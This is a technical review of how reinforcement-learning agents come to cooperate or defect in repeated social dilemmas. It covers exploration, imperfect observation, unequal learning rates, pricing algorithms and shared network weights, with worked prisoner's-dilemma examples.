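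The effect of a softmax temperature also depends on the size of the payoffs. Once the agents' estimates have adjusted, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on their choices as dividing the temperature by ten. This complicates a result in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010), where softmax Q-learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 12% of cases after 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An evolutionary search then found payoffs of T = 6.37, R = 3.01, P = −41.04 and S = −44.05, with which the learners almost always cooperated.

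The new payoffs widened the gaps between values relative to the temperature, which made the agents' choices less random. They also made the dilemma much milder. The gain from exploiting a cooperator was 3.36, while the loss from moving to mutual defection was 44.05. In the original game, both were 2. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

Policy-gradient methods often encourage exploration with an entropy bonus. The agent maximises its expected return plus β times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. In a single round of the reference game, the best policy under this objective cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/β)), which is 27% at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 0.1. A softmax agent with temperature β would cooperate with the same probability if it valued defection 1 higher than cooperation.

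Unlike epsilon-greedy exploration, the bonus changes the agent's objective. In repeated play it pulls both p and q toward 0.5, which pulls reciprocity toward zero. It can also make agents cooperate sometimes when they would otherwise always defect, which gives them a chance to discover a partner that reciprocates. It is unclear which effect is larger, because there seem to be no experiments that vary only the size of the bonus in a repeated social dilemma.

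### Annealed and constant exploration

Keeping exploration low from the start protects reciprocity but can trap learners in defection. *Learned Collusion* (2023) points out that an agent that tries cooperating with a partner that mostly defects will usually get a lower reward. Occasional experiments therefore reinforce its preference for defecting. Two agents that both prefer defection cooperate by accident in the same round once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1, but only once in 40,000 at ε = 0.01. Annealing, which starts with high exploration and gradually reduces it, makes accidental mutual cooperation more common early on, but neither partner responds reliably at that stage.

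In an early study of this trade-off, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners with different exploration schedules, memory lengths and ways of storing values. All the learners found the best response to a fixed tit-for-tat partner, but they had difficulty against other learners. Learners with longer exploration schedules did better, as did those with longer memories and those that used look-up tables instead of recurrent networks.

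Vassiliades and Christodoulou report that Sandholm and Crites's results included mutual cooperation in 50% of the final rounds, after 62.5 million rounds of play. In their own preliminary test, two Q-learners with a constant ε of 0.1 did not learn mutual cooperation in 60,000 rounds.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration to see high cooperation. The payoffs may have been a bigger obstacle, because Sandholm and Crites used a scaled-down version of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, Pavlov is never stable for learners that remember one round. More training would not change that, although longer histories allow other cooperative strategies. The same problem affects Vassiliades and Christodoulou's test, so its failure is not clear evidence against constant exploration.

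*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also found that agents can learn to cooperate when exploration is annealed. It compared exploration decay rates for two learners at γ = 0.95, and one schedule took longer to converge. The paper attributes much of the outcome to the exploration rate.

Bertrand and colleagues first trained a deep Q-network against a random opponent, which taught it to defect. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from fully random play to choosing the lower-rated move 1% of the time. It learned the cooperative Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations, so a random start does not always lead to permanent defection. In their tests with look-up tables and constant exploration, no run reached cooperation when the agents chose the lower-rated move 20% of the time (ε = 0.4 if the random choice includes both moves).

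## When agents cannot see who defected

Exploration makes an agent's moves unreliable. Poor information causes a similar problem even when every move is deliberate, because a partner can't respond correctly to a move it missed, misread or attributed to the wrong agent.

### What a reciprocator needs to know

To reciprocate, an agent has to detect a defection, identify the defector, and remember both until it meets that agent again. An agent with no memory and no record of past moves acts the same after cooperation as after defection. Its reciprocity is therefore zero, and a partner that cooperates with it loses c and gets nothing in return. Memoryless learners can still end up cooperating, for instance when outdated estimates keep them in cycles, but not because either one rewards the other.

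Misperception is an intermediate case. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p after it sees cooperation and q after it sees defection, but misreads a move with probability d. Its actual chance of cooperating is then

- (1 − d)p + dq after the agent cooperates,
- dp + (1 − d)q after the agent defects.

The difference is (1 − 2d)(p − q), so the partner's effective reciprocity is r(1 − 2d). With a perfect tit-for-tat partner (r = 1) and c/b = 0.5, cooperating is worthwhile only if 1 − 2d exceeds 0.5, which means d must be below 0.25. If the partner also explores at ε = 0.1, the limit on d falls to about 0.22.

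The two kinds of misreading, false alarms and missed defections, can occur at different rates. Effective reciprocity is then r × (1 − false alarm rate − missed defection rate). The table shows this value for tit-for-tat partners with b = 1 and c = 0.5.

| What the partner perceives | Effective reciprocity | Return minus cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Every move correctly | 1 | +0.5 |
| 10% of moves wrongly | 0.8 | +0.3 |
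| 25% of moves wrongly | 0.5 | 0 |
| All cooperation, but only 40% of defections | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| That one of four agents defected, but not which | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.5 |

In the fifth row, the partner responds to defection by punishing one of the four agents at random. If the other three cooperate, defecting raises an agent's chance of being punished from zero to a quarter. This increase may be too small to deter any defections, even if the partner detects all of them.

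Misreading also disrupts cooperation between agents that are already cooperating. As with random mistakes, two tit-for-tat players who misread moves at any constant rate cooperate only half the time in the long run. Two grim-trigger players do worse than they do with random mistakes. If misreading is the only error, they never return to cooperation, because a player that has defected once keeps defecting whatever it sees.

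### Limited views and ambiguous rewards

In Cleanup, an agent picking apples can't tell who is cleaning if the river is out of its view. In Harvest, an agent that arrives at a bare patch can tell that someone took the last apple, but not who.

A wider view doesn't necessarily solve this. The selfish agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained could see the whole map but rarely cleaned the river. To reciprocate, an agent with a full view would still need to tell the others apart and remember what each had done. With a partial view, it could also lose track of an agent that moved out of sight.

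An agent might instead infer defection from its own reward, but a low reward can also be bad luck. Suppose an agent finds an apple on 50% of steps when its partner shows restraint and on 40% when its partner over-harvests. If steps are independent, the average over 100 steps has a standard error of about 0.05, so the agent needs roughly that many steps to detect the difference. At γ = 0.99, a response 100 steps later carries 37% of the weight of an immediate one. With c/b = 0.5, that is too little to deter defection, even if the response is certain.

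Cooperation can be just as hard to detect. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) use the term "hidden gifts" for benefits from actions that the recipient can't be sure anyone took. Leaving an apple for someone else is one example, and an agent that doesn't notice the restraint can't reward it.

### What memory can restore

A recurrent network can remember earlier observations, which makes up for some of what an agent can't currently see. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, show how much a very short memory can help. In one of their single-agent tasks, the agent earns the most by alternating between two states, but it can't observe which one it is in. Without memory, it can do no better than act at random, for an average reward of zero. When it remembers its last action,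 it learns to alternate and earns the maximum of 1.

In a harder task, an agent had to navigate a small grid while sensing only whether there were walls to its east and west. Remembering either its last action or its last observation halved the gap between its best reward and that of an agent that could see its exact position.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* (2025) reports that ordinary recurrent agents trained only on the task reward formed structured internal representations of their partners. But those agents shared a single reward, so they had every incentive to use what they learned for the group's benefit.

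An agent with memory still can't recall an event it never observed, or tell apart two identical-looking agents after losing sight of them. Memory also doesn't create an incentive to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners in the Coin Game had recurrent networks and still took each other's coins. An untrained recurrent network can store a partner's last move, but like other untrained networks, it starts with reciprocity close to zero.

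The settings that help an agent with a limited view may also conflict with those that support reciprocity, which requires less exploration and more weight on future rewards. In the grid task, Barfuss and Mann found that the memoryless agent did best with more exploration and less weight on future rewards. Adding memory moved the best settings closer to those of the fully informed agent.

### Identifiable and anonymous players in Cleanup

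In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) varied what players of Cleanup knew about each other without changing the game's rules. They trained 120 agents for each condition, each with its own recurrent network, and tested them in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, every agent received data on how much each of the others had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, agents received this data only for others within nine squares.

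The identifiable groups cleaned more and earned higher collective returns. They also took turns at the river more often and divided it into territories less often. Groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

McKee and colleagues penalized each agent for cleaning less than the group average, and about 15 times less heavily for cleaning more, so the agents were not purely selfish. Each agent's reward therefore depended on what it knew about the others' cleaning. An anonymous agent that stayed in the orchard would miss much of that cleaning, which would lower its estimate of the average and reduce its penalty. The experiment shows that a concern for reputation works better when agents know what the others contribute, but not that selfish agents would start cleaning if they had the same information.

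The study also tested 120 people, who played seven episodes in each condition. They too cleaned more, earned more and took turns more often when identifiable. For the human players, the identifiable condition added both a different colour for each player and a bar showing how much each had contributed, so the result can't separate the effect of knowing who is who from the effect of knowing who did the work.

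### Records of past moves and the identity of opponents

Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma come closer to testing selfish learners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners on the reference matrix and let them choose their partners. Each agent based its choices on the last move it knew of from each of the others.

When Leung and colleagues' agents knew only what others had done to them directly, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. This rose above 40% when both agents in a pair learned from the choice of partner, not only the agent that chose. The researchers then let one randomly chosen third agent watch each game, and mutual cooperation rose above 90% in a population of 30. Without observers, an agent learns about a defector only after being exploited by it, and the defector can then move on to agents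 with no recent record of it.

In a separate test without observers, agents sometimes had access to everyone's latest move. Access 30% of the time was enough for about 85% mutual cooperation. A reputation system could spread such information further, but Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) point out in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* that deciding how to assess agents from partial information is difficult.

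But more information doesn't always help. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* tested 32 deep Q-learners, each with its own neural network, in a game where b was five times c. They too could choose their partners, and they saw one, five or ten of an opponent's past moves. In half of the settings, they also saw a code that identified the opponent.

When agents saw only one past move, adding the code cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they saw five or ten, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and the code made no significant difference. The study's explanation is that knowing identities makes learning easier for defectors than for cooperators. A defector mostly plays the agent it has chosen, so it only has to learn to exploit that one agent. Cooperators attract many partners and have to learn separately to retaliate against each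 defector among them. With a longer record, an agent can apply the same response to any opponent with a similar history.

Leung and colleagues' agents also needed to know who their partner was, but they used this information to look up the partner's last move and then applied the same rule to every partner. This difference may be why knowing a partner's identity helped in one experiment and did harm in the other.

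Without identity codes, agents that saw five or ten past moves took about twice as long to reach their highest level of cooperation as those that saw one. The study suggests that a longer record helps defectors choose easier victims by distinguishing agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate.

The same study also drew each agent's opponents at random from its neighbours on a network, and denser connections led to more mutual defection. On random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when any two agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked. A reciprocity of 0.2 would have been enough to reward cooperation at these payoffs. In small-world networks, where the average number of neighbours stayed at four, shorter paths between agents also led to more defection. The study attributes this to defection spreading faster through the network.

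### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) tested whether an agent could reciprocate without seeing its partner. In their Fishery game, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see what the other catches. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. Catching a young fish earns a reward of 1 and a mature one earns 3, so both agents do better if each leaves the young fish for the other.

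Agents trained on their own rewards tried to catch everything. Peysakhovich and Lerer then built a conditional cooperator in three steps:

1. They trained a selfish policy on each agent's own reward and a cooperative policy on the sum of both rewards.
2. They simulated games with a cooperative partner and with a defecting one, and used the results to set a threshold for the agent's total reward so far.
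3. During play, the agent followed the cooperative policy while its total was above the threshold and the selfish policy when it was below.

This agent kept cooperating with cooperators and kept defectors from fully exploiting it, so its own rewards gave it enough information to reciprocate. But the researchers wrote the rule themselves and trained the cooperative policy on shared reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a selfish learner would discover this strategy.

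They also found that the method can fail when losses are rare and large. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring a point earned a player 1 and cost its opponent 2. A partner playing against the conditional cooperator earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. The researchers then changed the penalty to a 10% chance of losing 20, which kept the average loss the same. In games of 1,000 steps, the partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting, because the agent could no longer reliably tell from its total reward what its partner was doing. A strategy based on the partner's actions instead of their results still made cooperation worthwhile, but it requires the agent to see those actions.

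Agents can sometimes coordinate without detecting defectors. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) modelled a fishery in which agents couldn't observe the fish stock or one another's effort, and found that they cooperated more when they could all see a common signal from the environment. Extra inputs can also help for reasons unrelated to reciprocity, as the training signals did in Weng and Lee's experiment.

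### When less information helps

Barfuss and Mann instead studied agents that are unsure which game they are playing. In each round, two memoryless learners face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability, and each may mistake one game for the other.

When both agents read the game correctly, they defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the Stag Hunt. A little noise in reading the game made them worse off, because they sometimes defected in a Stag Hunt by mistake. But above a critical level of noise, cooperating in both games became stable.

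An example with the reference prisoner's dilemma and a Stag Hunt with R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 shows why. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting instead of cooperating gains 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and loses 2 in the Stag Hunt. If an agent misreads the game with probability ν, defecting when it seems to be in a prisoner's dilemma gains (1 − ν) − 2ν, or 1 − 3ν, on average. This is negative when ν exceeds 1/3, so the agent then does better by cooperating. The table gives the average payoffs when agents can identify the game perfectly and when they cannot identify it at all.

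| Who can identify the game | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 1 only | 4.5 | 2.5 |

In the last case, agent 1 defects whenever the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Agent 2 keeps cooperating because it gains more in the Stag Hunt than it loses in the prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, when only one of Barfuss and Mann's learners was uninformed, the other exploited it. Shared ignorance is therefore hard to maintain, since each agent gains by becoming informed whether or not the other does. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to control the flow of information, or that the environment would have to limit it.

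## Unequal learning rates and who exploits whom

Two selfish learners in the same game can update at different speeds, for instance because one has a higher learning rate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this difference affects only how soon each learns to defect. In repeated play, each agent's gradient depends on the other's reciprocity, so the difference can also affect the direction in which their policies change and which agent benefits.

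### Two agents at two speed ratios

Suppose A and B play the repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. A is close to tit-for-tat, with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, so its reciprocity is 0.9. B has p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, so its reciprocity is 0.2. Each agent cooperates in half the rounds and earns 0.25 per round.

An agent's gradient has the same sign as br − c, where r is its partner's reciprocity. For B, br − c is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so B learns to cooperate more. For A, it is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so A learns to cooperate less. The table shows the results for a learning rate of 0.2 for the faster agent and 0.02 for the slower one.

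| Faster agent | Updates | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's reciprocity | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 5 | 78% | 83% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| B | 10 | 87% | 96% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| A | 5 | 38% | 50% | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| A | 10 | 29% | 49% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If B is faster, it learns to cooperate before A has lost much of its reciprocity. If A is faster, it exploits B, which has barely changed. But after ten updates, A earns more as the slow learner (0.52) than as the fast one (0.35), because its reciprocity has had time to change B's behaviour.

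Neither pair has settled after ten updates. When A is faster, its reciprocity falls below 0.5 at the 13th update, and B's gradient then turns negative too. When B is faster, it goes on to cooperate almost unconditionally, which gives A a reason to defect. A's reciprocity falls below 0.5 after about 55 updates, and B then starts learning to defect. When one learning rate is ten times the other, the slow learner only delays the decline.

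### Leaders and followers

When one agent learns much faster than the other, the slow agent acts as a leader and the fast one as a follower. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* describes the limit in which the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's goes to zero. The leader is almost fixed while the follower learns, so the follower has effectively reached its best response by the time the leader changes much.

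Whether the leader benefits depends on the policy it holds. The table gives average payoffs at b = 1 and c = 0.5 when the follower plays its best response.

| Leader's policy | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0 | Always cooperate | 0.7 | 0.1 |

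The follower exploits a leader that always cooperates, but reaches mutual cooperation with one that plays tit-for-tat. In the last row, the leader returns only 60% of the follower's cooperation, but the follower's best response is still to always cooperate because it would get nothing by defecting. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) credit Press and Dyson with the general result that a player with a suitable fixed strategy can exploit one that adapts to it.

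A slow naive learner won't stay at such a policy, however. Once the follower always cooperates, the leader keeps lowering p because its gradient holds the follower's policy fixed. The leader's payoff rises until its reciprocity drops below 0.5, and then the follower switches to defection. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader's update includes an extra term for how the follower will respond, which could stop the leader before that point. An agent that leads only because it learns slowly lacks this term.

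A very fast follower can also make learning harder for the leader. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) shows that reinforcement learning can diverge when opponents immediately play their best response.

### What speed changes and what it doesn't

Learning rates don't change which policies are Nash equilibria. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that if each player has one parameter, a Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio of learning rates is stable at every ratio. This doesn't hold in general when players have several parameters, as reactive agents do.

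The ratio of the players' learning rates can also determine which equilibrium they reach from a given starting point. In examples with two stable equilibria, *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) finds that unequal rates change which starting points lead to each one.

Lasting exploitation can also arise between learners of equal speed. Fujimoto and Kaneko studied pairs of reactive learners that both follow the same gradient-based rule. When greed is no larger than fear, as in the reference game and the donation game, the pairs end in either full cooperation or full defection. When greed is larger than fear, as with the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they can also settle into a stable state where one exploits the other.

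Both agents reciprocate in such a relationship, but one cooperates less than the other. The less cooperative agent often earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, and the exploited agent still earns more than it would from mutual defection. Neither agent's gradient leads it away from this outcome. Fujimoto and Kaneko report that stable exploitation also appears when the agents update at different speeds.

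Which agent exploits the other can depend on small differences at the start. In one set of runs, with R raised to 3.25, player 1 always started at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Player 2 also started at p = 0.9, but its starting q varied:

| Player 2's starting q | Final outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.25 | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 0.65 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.70 | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

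At 0.25, both players first learn to cooperate, but player 2 becomes too forgiving and player 1 exploits this. At 0.65, player 1 exploits player 2 so heavily early on that player 2 learns to punish it, which restores cooperation. At 0.70, player 2 punishes so much that player 1 learns to cooperate unconditionally, and player 2 exploits player 1.

### A population with varied learning rates

A large population can sustain reciprocity even though its members are as selfish as the agents in the pairs above. In Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation, from October 2026, 2,500 agents start with p and q drawn at random from 0.001 to 0.999. At every step, each agent plays all the others, then adjusts its p and q along the gradient of its average payoff. The two conditions differ only in learning rate. In one, every agent has a rate of 0.2, and in the other, each agent has its own fixed rate, drawn uniformly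 from 0.01 to 0.39.

With equal rates, the population ends up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. With varied rates, it approaches generous tit-for-tat, with p = 0.999 and q = 0.499. A population playing exactly that strategy would earn 0.499 per agent per round, compared with 0.4995 if everyone always cooperated.

Both populations begin in the same way and then separate:

1. **Forgiveness collapses.** Almost nobody's partners are reciprocal enough on average, so all agents lower both p and q. The fast learners become defectors first.
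2. **Nobody forgives.** Every agent's q reaches its minimum of 0.001, and for a long time only p changes.
3. **Reciprocity spreads or disappears.** If enough agents still have a high p, the others learn to reciprocate too. Otherwise they all drift to always defect.
4. **Forgiveness returns.** In the cooperative case, all agents reach p = 0.999 by step 5,800, with an average q of 0.41. The population then moves slowly toward generous tit-for-tat.

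The gradient lowers both p and q substantially while the population is still mixed, but a slow learner changes little in this first stage. By the time it has changed much, most of its partners are defectors. They rarely cooperate, so the agent's response to cooperation, p, hardly affects its payoff. Against a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. At a learning rate of 0.01, an agent that starts at q = 0.5 would take 100 steps to reach q = 0, and its p would fall by only about 0.0005 in that time.

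A few very reciprocal agents matter more than a high average p. When Wolfe and Plotkin's population with varied learning rates reached the unforgiving stage, it had a lower average p and more defectors than the population with equal rates, but its most reciprocal agents had a higher p.

Their formula for the gradient on p at this stage shows why that helps. If s is a partner's reciprocity and r the agent's own, the partner contributes an amount proportional to

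(bs − c)(1 + s) / (1 − rs)².

For an agent with r = 0.9, a partner with s = 0.9 contributes about +21 and a defector contributes −0.5, so one such partner outweighs about 42 defectors. For a defector (r = 0), the same partner contributes only +0.76 and outweighs only one defector. The reciprocal agents therefore recover first, and only then lead the defectors to recover.

Wolfe and Plotkin also swapped the learning rates once the agents had lost their forgiveness. A population that had learned at varied rates still reached cooperation when switched to a single, sufficiently low rate, and a population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when switched to varied rates. By then, the outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived, not on how fast the agents were learning.

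### What Wolfe and Plotkin proved

Their first theorem covers populations in which nobody forgives. It gives one condition that guarantees defection and another that guarantees a move to tit-for-tat. The second condition is that even a pure defector would gain by reciprocating more. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, this condition holds when the average of (s − 0.5)(1 + s) over the population is positive. If some agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, it holds when more than a third play tit-for-tat.

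The guarantee of tit-for-tat also assumes that agents can't start forgiving again, although they eventually would. When the two simulated populations first reached the unforgiving stage, neither met the condition for defection or the condition for tit-for-tat. The population with equal learning rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The population with varied rates started forgiving again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the evidence that it reaches cooperation comes only from simulation.

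The second theorem shows that when every agent has p = 0.999, generous tit-for-tat is the only equilibrium. At that strategy each agent's reciprocity is exactly c/b, so every gradient is zero. But if all agents become slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity falls below c/b and they all start learning to defect. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal learning rates then never returns to the equilibrium, provided the rate is not too high.

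In 500 simulations per condition, each with 250 agents, populations with varied learning rates always returned to high reciprocity after a disturbance, while populations with equal rates never did. The varied populations recovered, again, because their slow learners kept a high p.

### Where the result stops

Varied learning rates preserve existing reciprocity but can't create it. The simulated agents started with every combination of p and q, including many close to tit-for-tat. At some low ratios of benefit to cost, no spread of learning rates led to cooperation. The agents also used their exact gradient against the whole population and could respond only to a partner's last move.

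Noisy updates can save a large population from defection but rarely save an isolated pair. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 such pairs, all learning at the same rate. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs cooperated less than 5% of the time. The remaining 1.1% stayed close to full cooperation.

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that two agents cooperated most often when their learning rates were similar, although the pattern was not perfectly regular. The agents learn a probabilistic model of the game instead of following a reward gradient, and they reach lasting cooperation only if both try cooperating at the same moment. Agents with equal rates change strategy together, whereas agents with different rates can try cooperating at different moments and settle on mutual defection.

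### Win or learn fast

An agent can also vary its own learning rate during training. Bowling and Veloso proposed the "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF) principle in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002). Under WoLF, an agent learns slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the version for Q-learners, in which the agent keeps a running average of its past policies. The agent is winning if its current policy has a higher expected value than that average policy, according to its current Q-values.

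Learning faster when losing can stop the players in matching pennies from circling away from the equilibrium, as they do at equal, constant rates. Suppose each player learns at rate δ_w when its payoff is above the equilibrium value of 0 and at a higher rate δ_l when it is below. One player is always winning and the other losing, so their learning rates always differ. For small steps, each quarter turn multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(δ_w/δ_l). If players learn four times as fast when losing, the distance halves every quarter turn.

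In a restricted class of matrix games, ordinary gradient learners' payoffs converge only when averaged over time. Bowling and Veloso showed in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* (2001) that WoLF makes both strategies and payoffs converge to a Nash equilibrium in these games. But *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (2014) found that one WoLF variant kept oscillating in Shapley's game, which has three moves per player.

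Convergence to a Nash equilibrium is not enough in social dilemmas, because in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it means mutual defection. An agent that is learning to defect always defects more than its past average, and its Q-values favour defection. The Q-learning version of WoLF therefore classifies the agent as winning throughout, even as both agents' payoffs fall, and uses the slower learning rate, which delays the decline but does not reverse it.

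Munoz de Cote and colleagues designed a later variant, "Change or Learn Fast", to help self-interested agents cooperate in repeated games, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). An agent using it learns slowly when its rewards are changing unexpectedly and quickly when they are stable, so it reacts less to rewards that a partner's learning has made unreliable.

*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) also adjusts an agent's learning rate, based on the agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action. The method keeps regret low in games with any number of players. But low regret doesn't imply cooperation either, since an agent that always defects in the one-round prisoner's dilemma has no regret.

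### Tests with deep learners and pricing algorithms

The clearest test of unequal learning rates in deep reinforcement learning comes from cooperative tasks. In *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023) trained one agent at a high learning rate while the others learned slowly, and rotated the fast role among the agents at regular intervals. This gives the fast agent a steadier target while the others keep learning.

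They illustrate the problem with three agents that each make a noisy estimate of the same number and want the average of their estimates to be accurate. If all three choose their best response at the same time, each corrects the group's error as though the others won't, and together they overshoot. The error then changes sign and grows by a third every round, whereas it shrinks if the agents take turns.

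Nekoei and colleagues tested versions of PPO and deep Q-learning on 12 tasks, including StarCraft battles and a robot warehouse. In most tasks, agents that learned at different speeds did better than agents that learned at equal speeds or took strict turns learning. But the agents shared a common goal, so the study can't show whether a steadier target makes selfish agents cooperate.

Pricing experiments do involve selfish learners. Two firms' algorithms set prices repeatedly. Both firms profit if prices stay high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) finds that an algorithm that explores more learns sooner that undercutting pays, and exploits its slower rival until the rival learns this too. This resembles the pair above in which A was faster. Each firm therefore has an incentive to make its algorithm explore more, and the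 added exploration makes high prices harder to sustain.

Other differences in speed can have the opposite effect. The same paper describes work by Brown and MacKay (2023) in which firms that update their prices at different frequencies end up with prices above the competitive level. These firms use simple rules that respond to the rival's latest price rather than learning by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports results supporting Brown and MacKay's conclusion that different update frequencies can increase collusion.

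The timing of updates matters separately from their speed. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulated Q-learners with no memory of past prices. The learners cooperated more, by colluding on price, when they updated at the same time, and their prices were close to competitive when they never updated simultaneously. Banchio and Mantegazza also connect collusion to differences in update speed between a single agent's actions.

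No one seems to have reproduced Wolfe and Plotkin's population result with neural networks. Giving a group of deep learners different learning rates would probably not be enough, because newly initialised networks start with reciprocity close to zero, so the slow learners would have little to preserve. A fair test would also need to start some networks with reciprocal policies, for example by first training them against tit-for-tat partners, and then compare equal and varied rates from the same starting population.

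## Shared weights and identical agents as a hidden source of cooperation

Many deep reinforcement learning experiments train all agents with one set of network weights, which is called parameter sharing. This speeds up training because each agent learns from the others' experience. But it also makes every agent's partner a copy of itself, and some ways of training copies lead to cooperation that separate selfish learners would not reach.

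### What sharing does to the update

Researchers use similar words for three different set-ups:

- **Shared weights with selfish updates:** both agents act from one network. The algorithm works out how each agent's own moves affected its own return, then averages the two corrections.
- **Self-play against a copy:** a learner trains against its current policy or an earlier one. The update treats the copy as fixed, and the copy catches up later.
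- **One policy optimised through both seats:** the update includes the fact that changing the weights changes both players' moves.

In the reference game, the first agent's expected payoff is 1 + 3x₂ − x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the two agents' probabilities of cooperating. Suppose both use the same probability, x. A selfish update differentiates each agent's payoff only with respect to its own probability, so the derivative is −1 for each agent and x falls. Self-play against a copy also gives −1. Optimising through both seats sets x₁ = x₂ = x before differentiating, so the payoff becomes 1 + 2x, its derivative is +2, and x rises.

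Starting from x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, a selfish update lowers each agent's payoff from 2 to 1.8, as before. An update that takes the gradient through both seats raises x to 0.7 and the payoff to 2.4. In code, the difference can be a single term. A policy-gradient method computes a gradient of −1 if it uses an agent's return to adjust the probabilities of only that agent's moves, and +2 if it adjusts the probabilities of both agents' moves.

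An agent gains the extra +3 from its partner's cooperation. In a symmetric game, the partner gains the same amount from the agent's cooperation, so optimising through both player positions has the same effect as rewarding each agent with the sum of both returns. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves this equivalence for symmetric games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game.

The method in that paper uses the effect deliberately. It trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent whose policy takes the agent's policy as an input. Agents trained against such rational opponents tend to count on leniency and exploit it to some extent, so the method adds a second training objective that encourages the agent to cooperate with itself. The paper calls this objective "self-play with reward sharing", which makes clear that the agent's incentive has changed, whereas "self-play"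 alone would hide the change.

The choice between −1 and +2 resembles the philosophical dispute over Newcomb's problem. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits Brams and Lewis with pointing out that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent is much like this problem. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a small visible prize alone. A player who treats the box's contents as fixed takes both the box and the visible prize, just as an agent defects if it treats its copy's move as fixed.

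If players can tell that they are identical, cooperation can be an equilibrium. For example, each could submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But learners may not find such an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports that best-response learning failed to converge to the cooperative equilibria, both in its own experiments and in earlier work by Hutter.

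### When both agents always make the same move

Sharing weights can produce cooperation even when each agent learns only from its own reward, provided the agents always make the same move. Suppose two agents use one Q-table, have no memory of earlier rounds and always choose the higher-rated move. Both look up the same two values, so their moves always match. Each agent then receives 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and never sees the 4 for defecting against a cooperator or the 0 for cooperating against a defector.

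Suppose the table starts at 1.5 for cooperation and 2 for defection, with α = 0.1, γ = 0 and one update per round.

1. Both agents defect and receive 1. The estimate for defection falls, and after seven updates it is below 1.5.
2. Both switch to cooperation in the same round and receive 3. The estimate for cooperation rises to 1.65 and then continues toward 3.
3. The estimate for defection stays at about 1.48, so neither agent defects again.

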